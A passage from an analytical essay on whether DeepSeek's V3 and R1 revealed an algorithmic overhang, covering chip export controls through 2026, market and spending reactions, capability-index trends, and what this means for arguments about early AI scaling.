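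On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Among methods that used a measurable amount of compute in experiments, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Barnett found that experimental compute rose with the size of the available hardware. The growth could mean that good ideas are becoming harder to find, or that researchers with larger clusters run larger experiments. He notes that his figures are a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required.

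### An experiment that could separate the two views

There is a good case that early scaling helped create V3's savings. Mixture of experts had been public since 2017, but its value may have been modest until developers could train models large enough to benefit. Larger runs also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would be very unlikely to miss it.

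That example also shows how scaling can make a jump larger. According to Forethought, a method that gives a threefold gain if researchers find it today might give a hundredfold gain if they find it years later, when training runs are much bigger. Early scaling therefore reduces the risk of a sudden jump only if researchers find the new methods soon after they become useful.

The main argument that efficiency gains don't require new chips is that discovering them takes little compute. An experiment of 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in the largest training runs of 2025, would have taken V3's cluster less than two days. A company with a few thousand chips could therefore go on testing ideas at this scale for years. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation, but that would also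 be a gain on existing hardware.

On this evidence, scale probably affected the size of V3's savings more than their discovery. To test whether the savings grow with scale, researchers could train a sparse model like V3 and a dense one on the same data at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, then measure how much more compute the dense model needs to match the sparse one. If it needs about twice as much at every scale, the saving was available to developers of any size, but if the multiple rises from 2 to 10, scaling produced most of the saving. Even if matching the largest sparse model took 10²⁴ FLOP, that run would cost only about $1.6 million at V3's chip speed and hourly price.

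Whether discovering new methods depends on growing compute is harder to test. The best test would be a laboratory whose total compute stayed the same for several years while its rivals' kept growing, and which worked without their papers and model outputs. The last condition rules out DeepSeek. If the laboratory still found new methods as quickly as its rivals, and those methods also worked in much larger runs, efficiency gains could clearly be found without more chips. If its progress slowed, growing compute must have been driving the discoveries.

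## Chip scarcity and the dispute over export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so DeepSeek could not simply buy the chips its American rivals used. One popular explanation of V3 is that these limits pushed DeepSeek to find savings that richer laboratories had neglected. If this is right, algorithmic slack builds up when compute is plentiful, because a company that can always buy more chips has less reason to look for better methods. Years of heavy spending could then leave more slack than a shortage would.

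### The case that scarcity drove the savings

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip for V3. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the 2022 export rule limited the combination of a chip's computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia created the H800, with slower links, to comply with that limit.

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model because of the traffic between its experts. DeepSeek says it overcame this bottleneck by designing its algorithms and software around the hardware. Besides using DualPipe, it cut memory use enough to train V3 without tensor parallelism. This common technique splits single matrix multiplications among several chips, which must then exchange results in every layer. A company with faster links would have had less reason to avoid it.

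DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He described the ban as an obstacle and did not say it had led to DeepSeek's ideas. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025), which summarises his two interviews with 36Kr, emphasises instead that he valued innovation without immediate profit and wanted to show that Chinese teams were capable of "hardcore innovation".

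Other people in the Chinese industry made the link to scarcity more directly. On 26 January 2025 the investment firm Shixiang held a closed discussion with dozens of researchers, investors and engineers, and *The View from China* includes translated notes from it. According to the notes, small companies with few chips have to put efficiency first, while large ones want the best model as soon as possible. A company can pursue both low costs and larger clusters, but the restrictions made low costs the main option in China. The notes also describe the American use of chips as "too extravagant".

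The participants said that a rich company might ignore a good method because a technique that saves compute on 2,000 chips may not work well on 10,000, where stability matters more. Meta gave a similar reason for making Llama 3 a dense model.

The notes are less reliable about American laboratories' practices. According to the notes, DeepSeek mainly used 8-bit numbers while American companies used 16-bit ones, but SemiAnalysis reported that the leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers (FP8) for some time.

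### The case that it did not

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, and that export controls were not the main reason it innovated. His argument relies on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, a number he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

The Shixiang participants disputed Amodei's figure for DeepSeek's chips. They counted 10,000 older A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s from public information. If they were right, DeepSeek had far fewer chips than Amodei thought. Outsiders can't settle this because DeepSeek has not published its total.

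Access to chips doesn't predict which of four companies used mixture of experts, the method behind most of V3's saving. Google developed the method and used it in Gemini 1.5 despite having plenty of chips. Meta also had plenty and trained a dense Llama. Among companies subject to the export rules, DeepSeek used mixture of experts for V3, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was dense. Four companies are too few to rule out that chip scarcity influenced these choices.

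DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is also weaker evidence of algorithmic overhang than it first appears, because much of it compensated for the H800's slower links. A method that helps H800s run almost as well as chips with faster links may offer little to a company that already has the faster chips, in which case that company was not neglecting a large saving.

The export rule was not the only cause of the bottleneck. DualPipe mainly hides traffic between servers, which passes through separate network equipment. DeepSeek's links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, and "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports the same speed for the H100 cluster that trained Meta's 405B model. A company training V3's design on H100s would therefore have faced much the same problem between servers. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that "we" had noticed quite early that it was possible to train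 around low bandwidth, so at least one American company knew such methods were possible.

DeepSeek gave up work on images and other media to concentrate on language, which may explain some of its success. The Shixiang notes suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may have found other uses of their compute more valuable than the work DeepSeek did. The participants thought DeepSeek might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 chips, which suggests that they saw the shortage as a handicap as well as an incentive.

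Chip scarcity probably made DeepSeek put more effort into engineering, but there is little evidence that it produced the largest savings. The best evidence that companies with abundant chips leave efficiency gains unused comes from Meta, which had enough chips to choose a less efficient dense design for Llama 3.1. But Meta switched to mixture of experts only nine months later, with Llama 4.

### Whether efficiency weakens or strengthens the controls

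V3's low cost led some people to conclude that restricting chips was pointless. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's releases made export controls more important. He expected companies to put any savings into better models, which would make each chip more valuable.

More efficient methods weaken export controls meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, but they don't shrink a lead that depends on having more chips. Suppose one country has a million chips and another has 50,000, and both adopt a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The first country still has 20 times as much effective compute, and its lead, measured in chips running the old method, grows from 950,000 to 9.5 million. But the second country can now do anything that used to take 500,000 chips.

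Amodei was mainly interested in whether the United States would keep its lead over China. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027, and he thought well-enforced export controls would determine whether China could do it at about the same time as the United States. He didn't think DeepSeek's chips showed that the controls had failed, because the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but it is hard to hide $10 billion and even harder to hide $100 billion.

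He also made a safety argument. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could use perhaps six months of that lead to make its own systems safe, but that if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind.

Amodei's essay drew a lot of criticism in China. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reproduces a widely shared rebuttal by a Chinese engineer. He agrees with Amodei that V3 was a predictable step and that DeepSeek's strength was engineering, not a new scientific idea. But he concludes that any team with enough capital and skill could have done the same, including a Chinese team without OpenAI's data. He says export controls make top chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs, but can't decide the outcome. He expects that capital markets, supply chains and Chinese hardware will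 eventually provide ways around the controls. He thinks AI is more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons.

Amodei and the engineer disagree less about the long run than their tone suggests. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest. The engineer gives no dates. If AI develops as fast as Amodei expects, a delay of a few years could matter enormously, but if it develops more slowly, the engineer's argument is stronger. We can't tell from V3's training cost how fast AI is developing.

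Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has a different objection to strict controls. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), he argues that bans force Chinese competitors to innovate and become more competitive. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) make a similar prediction. Nvidia has a financial interest in the question. The argument concerns hardware supply, so it would hold even if DeepSeek had found no algorithmic savings.

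Lennart Heim, then a compute policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in January 2025 that export controls act with a delay. DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023, so a model trained on them in late 2024 did not test the stricter rules. Heim expected a chip shortage to limit a company's experiments and the number of users it could serve more than it would limit any single training run.

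The Shixiang participants agreed with part of this. They said followers may need a tenth of the compute, but only because explorers have already trained many models, most of which the public never sees. They concluded that no company has enough compute. *The View from China* notes that Heim, his co-author Sihao Huang and Miles Brundage had said the same in ChinaTalk. This position fits V3 best because it explains how a company could do one training run cheaply and still be short of chips for everything else.

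### The chip rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The rules changed many times, sometimes in opposite directions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them.

- *October 2022.* The first controls barred sales of the H100 to China. Nvidia developed the H800 to comply with them.
- *October 2023.* BIS closed that gap and banned the H800. Nvidia could still sell the H20. BIS also barred companies from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not expressly say whether this covered renting out computing time.
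- *January to December 2025.* In January the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration dropped it in May without ever enforcing it. In April the government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant such licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip from the H100's generation, to approved Chinese customers.
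- *January 2026.* BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse H200 licences with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips passing through the country faced a 25% tariff.
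- *July and August 2026.* Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports of H200s had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.
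- *November 2026.* A new rule restricted remote access to chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing controls. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without giving a reason.
- *December 2026.* Congressional leaders agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, one would require location tracking, and one concerns the machines that make chips. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the package.

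The November rule limits computing power, so efficient methods affect what it can prevent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share their work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

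Training V3 on 750 chips of similar speed to DeepSeek's would take about five months, and R1's additional training about eight days. A Chinese company could therefore repeat both runs without exceeding the limit. But 750 chips would be far too few for a laboratory that wanted to test many new ideas at that scale or serve millions of users.

### Whether chip limits held Chinese laboratories back

Chinese companies have tried to buy far more chips than they received. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba sought about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000. Companies may ask for more than they need when they expect a partial refusal, so the gap may overstate the shortage. But Alibaba and ByteDance also commented on the proposed sale conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government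 feedback* (2026), which suggests that the chips mattered to them.

By 2026, American policy was no longer the only cause of the shortage. Washington had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing data reported by Business Today and in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Beijing then kept most of the H200s out to encourage companies to use domestic processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

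This could mean that Chinese officials didn't consider the shortage serious, or that they accepted slower short-term progress to build a chip industry that foreign governments couldn't cut off. A company with ten thousand H200s could repeat V3's training in less than two weeks, so it isn't short of chips by 2024 standards. But it has only a tiny fraction of the millions that Amodei estimates the most advanced systems need.

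Chinese companies also used chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began renting computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, The Vanguard USA reports. Even the lower figure is 44 times what Amodei thought DeepSeek's 50,000 chips had cost. Not all of that revenue comes from Chinese demand, since the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to five countries, including those four. Some chips also reached China illegally. Huang conceded under oath in December 2026 that buyers had diverted some of Nvidia's chips there, according to The Business Times. The controls were therefore looser in practice than on paper. Chinese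 models stayed a few months behind American ones under these conditions, which doesn't show how well Chinese laboratories would do with only the chips the rules allowed.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories have said that a lack of compute held them back. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, a later model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba needed most of its own to meet customer demand. These statements may partly be excuses for lagging behind, but they describe the effects Heim predicted.

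The November rule could provide a better test if BIS enforces it and Chinese chip production doesn't quickly make up the shortfall. If scarcity leads to better methods, Chinese laboratories should need less compute than American ones to reach the same new capability, even after accounting for what they save by copying. If scarcity mainly prevents experiments, they should fall further behind.

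## What happened to markets, spending and capabilities afterwards

The leading American laboratories could buy far more chips than DeepSeek, and from January 2025 they could also read how it had trained V3 and R1. Their later progress and spending are therefore a test of how much its methods were worth. If the releases had revealed a large saving that anyone could use at once, the companies with the most compute should have jumped ahead within a year or so. They should have spent less on chips if efficiency could replace compute.

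### The market fall of 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares closed 16.86% lower that Monday, wiping out $589 billion of market value, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the biggest one-day loss ever for a US company. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell over 19%, the US-listed shares of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell over 15%, and TSMC's supplier ASML fell nearly 8%.

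Investors seem to have concluded that American companies faced stronger competition and that AI would need less hardware. Losses outside the chip industry suggest that the second concern mattered a lot. PC Gamer's *Nvidia share price plummets as it loses more than $600B in valuation* mentions Constellation Energy, which planned to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to power Microsoft's data centres. Its shares lost more than 20% in a few days, although a Chinese chatbot would do little harm to an electricity company unless data centres needed less power.

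Investors reacted a month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost, which shows that they were responding to publicity as well as to new information. Johnston (2025), an analyst at 451 Research, attributes the delay to R1's release and the popularity of DeepSeek's app in the United States. DeepSeek also priced R1 low, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

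Johnston thought the releases had cast doubt on several assumptions behind AI investment, including that models would keep getting larger and that only a few companies could afford to build the best ones. But he didn't expect demand for chips to fall. Cheaper models could attract more users, and most large models need these chips to run as well as to train.

Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day. The company's market value, about $3.5 trillion before the fall, passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors had evidently stopped believing that efficient models would ruin the market for chips, although share prices also reflect many other things.

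### Why cheaper training can raise spending

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the worry about chips by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion but thought the paradox was a poor argument for it. Most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and the effect varies from one market to another.

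Epoch AI's argument relies instead on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other goods and services when AI gets cheaper. In the standard textbook model, if *p* is the price of AI relative to everything else and σ is the elasticity, then:

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ *p*^(1 − σ)

Suppose better methods halve the price of AI. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other things people pay for, is 2, buyers use four times as much AI relative to those other things, so relative spending on AI doubles. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by about 30%. Cheaper AI therefore raises relative spending on AI if it can easily replace other things, such as human labour.

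Better methods also increase what a company can gain from a very large training run. Epoch AI calls this the performance effect. It expects the effect from latent attention, shared experts and the new way of balancing experts, because all three should still help at scales nobody had yet tried. Distillation mostly makes existing abilities available to more developers, so it gives companies less reason to build larger clusters.

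Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era while algorithms improved rapidly. Better algorithms therefore don't always reduce spending, but this doesn't show that they caused the increase, because spending might have grown just as fast without them.

The history of ordinary computers suggests that the trend may not continue indefinitely. Computing got more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006, and until 2000 spending on computers grew as a share of the economy, to about 1% of GDP. After the dot-com crash the share declined, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, since few people need a second mobile phone. It expects AI to avoid saturation if AI can do most human work. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, a hundred times what the country spent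 on computing hardware. If AI remains roughly at the level of early-2025 chatbots, spending should eventually fall.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Spending did not fall after DeepSeek's releases. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). These figures cover all their capital projects, but AI data centres account for much of the growth. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the American data-centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

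The 2026 figure is a better test than the 2025 one, because companies order chips and start buildings long in advance and had settled part of their 2025 spending before they heard of R1. OpenAI and its partners, for example, had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, days before the market fell. By 2026, companies had had plenty of time to cut back if DeepSeek's methods had made their plans unnecessary.

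It's hard to say how much DeepSeek contributed to the increase. SemiAnalysis wrote on 31 January 2025 that the new models had already created enough demand to affect the price of H100 and H200 chips. But AI companies were also gaining customers, reasoning models needed more compute for each answer, and none of the large companies wanted to fall behind the others. The spending record is strong evidence that efficiency did not replace compute, but it is little help in estimating how much algorithmic slack there was, because a company that discovers a large saving may have even more reason to buy chips.

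### Testing for a jump in capabilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on a single scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that it draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *b* and a slope *a*, choosing the values that best fit this equation:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

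A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The table lists the models that set a new record, starting with o1. The last column gives values from a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the records set by reasoning models. The line rises by 14 points a year.

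| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
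| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |

We can use Meta's Llama models to estimate how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 50 times as much compute. It scores 13.6 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 15 points. If DeepSeek's methods had suddenly made the leading laboratories ten times as efficient, the record score should have risen by 8 to 15 points on top of normal progress.

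In the year after o1, the record rose by 12.4 points, slightly less than the long-run trend of 14 points a year. That rise could have included an extra 8 points only if all other progress had nearly stopped. Part of the rise was also unrelated to DeepSeek, since OpenAI had shown results from o3 before R1 came out.

The index shows a jump for reasoning models, so it can detect one of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 beat o1-mini by another 6. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the last by more than 3.2 points. Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning training gave about a tenfold gain, so a tenfold gain from V3's methods should have been about as visible.

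A smaller gain could easily have gone unnoticed. Doubling efficiency would add only 2 to 5 points, spread over several releases, and the 90% interval for a single model is often that wide. V3's score of 133.1, for example, has an interval of 128.6 to 135.6. The table also compares records with a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to those same records, which makes progress look steadier than it may have been.

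V3's savings were in pretraining, so models without reasoning training should provide a cleaner test. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6, and its GPT-4.1, released in April, scored 137.5. But GPT-4.1 came out less than four months after V3, which may have been too soon for OpenAI to use anything it learned from DeepSeek.

AI capabilities began improving faster before V3's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares a single straight-line trend with two joined lines and puts the most likely break at 8 April 2024. Its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval includes the release of DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024, but other laboratories would have needed months to train and release models that used V2's methods.

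Progress on another measure sped up before V3. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024, while a LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates it to February or March. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the faster progress to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

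There was no delayed jump by the summer of 2026 either. In mid-August Claude Fable 5 still held the record, although the trend line had reached 164.5. Any later jump would come more than a year and a half after V3 and would have other plausible causes. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, though METR admitted that the public has to rely heavily on its judgement.

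### Who adopted DeepSeek's methods

The clearest signs of adoption come from other developers of open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely follows V3's design and uses latent attention. Meta and Alibaba, which had both built dense models in 2024, released large mixture-of-experts models in April 2025, although neither needed DeepSeek to learn about that method. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, scored 139.6, within a tenth of a point of R1. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored only 133.0, about the same as V3, so switching to mixture-of-experts evidently did not guarantee a large improvement.

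Some companies copied DeepSeek's business strategy or used its models. Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek as a motive for releasing ERNIE 4.5 as an open-weight model. Microsoft and Perplexity began offering DeepSeek's models to customers within weeks. Leading American companies rarely publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell how many of DeepSeek's methods they adopted.

Epoch AI's compute estimates show whether other companies reached similar efficiency. They include training after the base model. The time horizons are METR's.

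| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 | 19 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 18 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | 110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.7 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 137 |
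| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 | 54 |

V3 did about as well as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both measures, with an eighth of Sonnet's estimated compute. This weakens Amodei's case that V3 was merely on trend, which relied on V3 being the weaker model. However, Epoch AI estimated Sonnet's compute from Amodei's vague statement about its cost, and the October 2024 version of Sonnet was better than V3 on both measures.

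OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took slightly more compute to train than R1 and scored one point higher. By August 2025, OpenAI could therefore train a model about as efficiently as DeepSeek, whether it had copied DeepSeek's methods or already had its own.

Kimi K2 Thinking shows that some algorithmic overhang remained after V3. Less than ten months after R1, it scored 6.4 points higher with about the same training compute. That is about 8 points a year, more than half the rate at which the frontier improved. Moonshot may have had help from stronger models, since Anthropic later accused it of distilling Claude on a large scale.

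Kimi K2 Thinking also came within a point of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 120 times as much training compute. If Moonshot's efficiency had carried over to a training run as large as Grok 4's, the resulting model should have scored at least 163, roughly the record as of June 2026. No model released in 2025 came close to that score.

One explanation is that xAI used its chips badly, and Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size. Another is that much of Moonshot's efficiency would not have carried over. METR's tests support this second explanation, because Grok 4 could handle tasks twice as long as Kimi K2 Thinking, a difference that barely shows in the index. A follower can apparently match a leader on common benchmarks with fewer resources than it would need to match it on long practical tasks.

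### DeepSeek's later models

If DeepSeek had a lasting efficiency advantage, its later models should have stayed as close to the frontier as R1, or moved ahead. The table compares each model with the record at the time. The last column gives the time since any model first reached the same score.

| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | Record at the time | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 | 3.5 |
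| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 1 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 147.1 | 5.5 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | 150.0 | 5.5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 | 7.5 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 | 8.5 |
| V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 154.4 | 162.5 | 7.5 |
| V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 6 |

R1 was the closest DeepSeek came to the leading American models. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that the gaps would grow as companies learned to use more compute for reasoning training. It thought o1 had been unusually easy to match because this training was so new that large gains still took little compute. By April 2026, DeepSeek was more than eight months behind. Epoch AI also quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

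DeepSeek also lost its lead among Chinese developers. In January 2025, R1 scored about 6 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) both scored higher than the updated V4 Pro.

Still, DeepSeek kept making large improvements to its existing models. It developed V3.2 by training V3 further, without building a new base model, and the score rose by 13 points in a year. Most of that gain came from reasoning training, which had already proved effective in R1. The updated V4 Pro gained 6 points over the April version in less than four months, nearly as much as R1 had gained over V3.

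These scores don't show whether DeepSeek repeated V3's saving. That would require comparing V4's training compute with that of other models of similar quality. DeepSeek's finances also matter. SemiAnalysis says High-Flyer originally paid for DeepSeek itself because outside investors had little interest in an AI company without a business model. If DeepSeek later had more money for chips, it could have kept its place without any new saving, so V4's position six to eight months behind the leaders is compatible with either a cheap or an expensive training run.

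### How slack could exist without a jump

The algorithmic overhang could have been large even though the capability index followed a smooth trend. The simplest explanation is that the leading laboratories already had equivalent methods when V3 came out. Their earlier scores would then include the gain, and DeepSeek's paper would have helped only companies that lacked those methods.

Companies may also have used better methods to make cheaper models, and the record score doesn't measure that. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 141.1 in August 2025, less than 2 points below o1, which had held the record eight months earlier.

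The index is an average and covers some fields much better than others, so it could also miss a jump in a single field. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that progress had sped up on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers. A sudden improvement in persuasion or scientific judgement might hardly affect any of them.

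The essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection, that equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a straight line on the index could hide a real acceleration. The clear jump for o1 suggests that the index can detect large changes, but doesn't prove that it would detect all of them.

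Frequent releases also make progress look smoother. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index changed 17 times after February 2024 and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. A company that made a large discovery could release its benefits in several steps, or use the best version internally first. Ho and colleagues add that their method for finding accelerations looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

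Finally, the record reflects both physical compute and efficiency. If efficiency had jumped in 2025 while growth in the best models' training compute had slowed, the index could have stayed on the same trend. Checking this would require knowing the training compute of each record-holder, and even for GPT-5, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

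## What the case implies for the early-scaling argument

If the leading laboratories had suddenly become ten times as efficient, the best models should have jumped ahead in the year after V3, and they did not. But the early-scaling argument is about future jumps. It rests on five premises, and DeepSeek's results matter far more for some than for others.

### The premises in turn

V3 and R1 have little bearing on the premise that the hardware overhang is smaller now than it will be later. The size of that overhang depends on how many chips are idle and how much money companies are holding back. By Andy Jones's 2020 figures, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about 4,000 times as much on capital projects in a year as GPT-3 had cost to train. In 2026 the four largest spenders planned capital spending averaging $181 billion each. That is roughly 200 times the cost of a training run the size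 of Grok 4's, which would be about $800 million at V3's price per FLOP. Early scaling has used up much, but not all, of the unspent money.

The premise that chips accumulate whether or not AI companies buy them looks weaker after DeepSeek, because spending on chips rose even as models became cheaper to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could produce this, in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. It cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Supply would hardly have grown so fast without AI companies' orders, so if they had waited to scale, far fewer idle chips would probably have accumulated.

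DeepSeek's example is good evidence that one company can catch up, which seems to support the premise that a laboratory that waits can quickly make up the lost ground. It is weak evidence about an industry that restarts after a pause, because DeepSeek caught up while other companies were still scaling. It could use their papers and learn from o1 that reasoning training worked. If the whole industry paused, no company would be ahead for others to follow.

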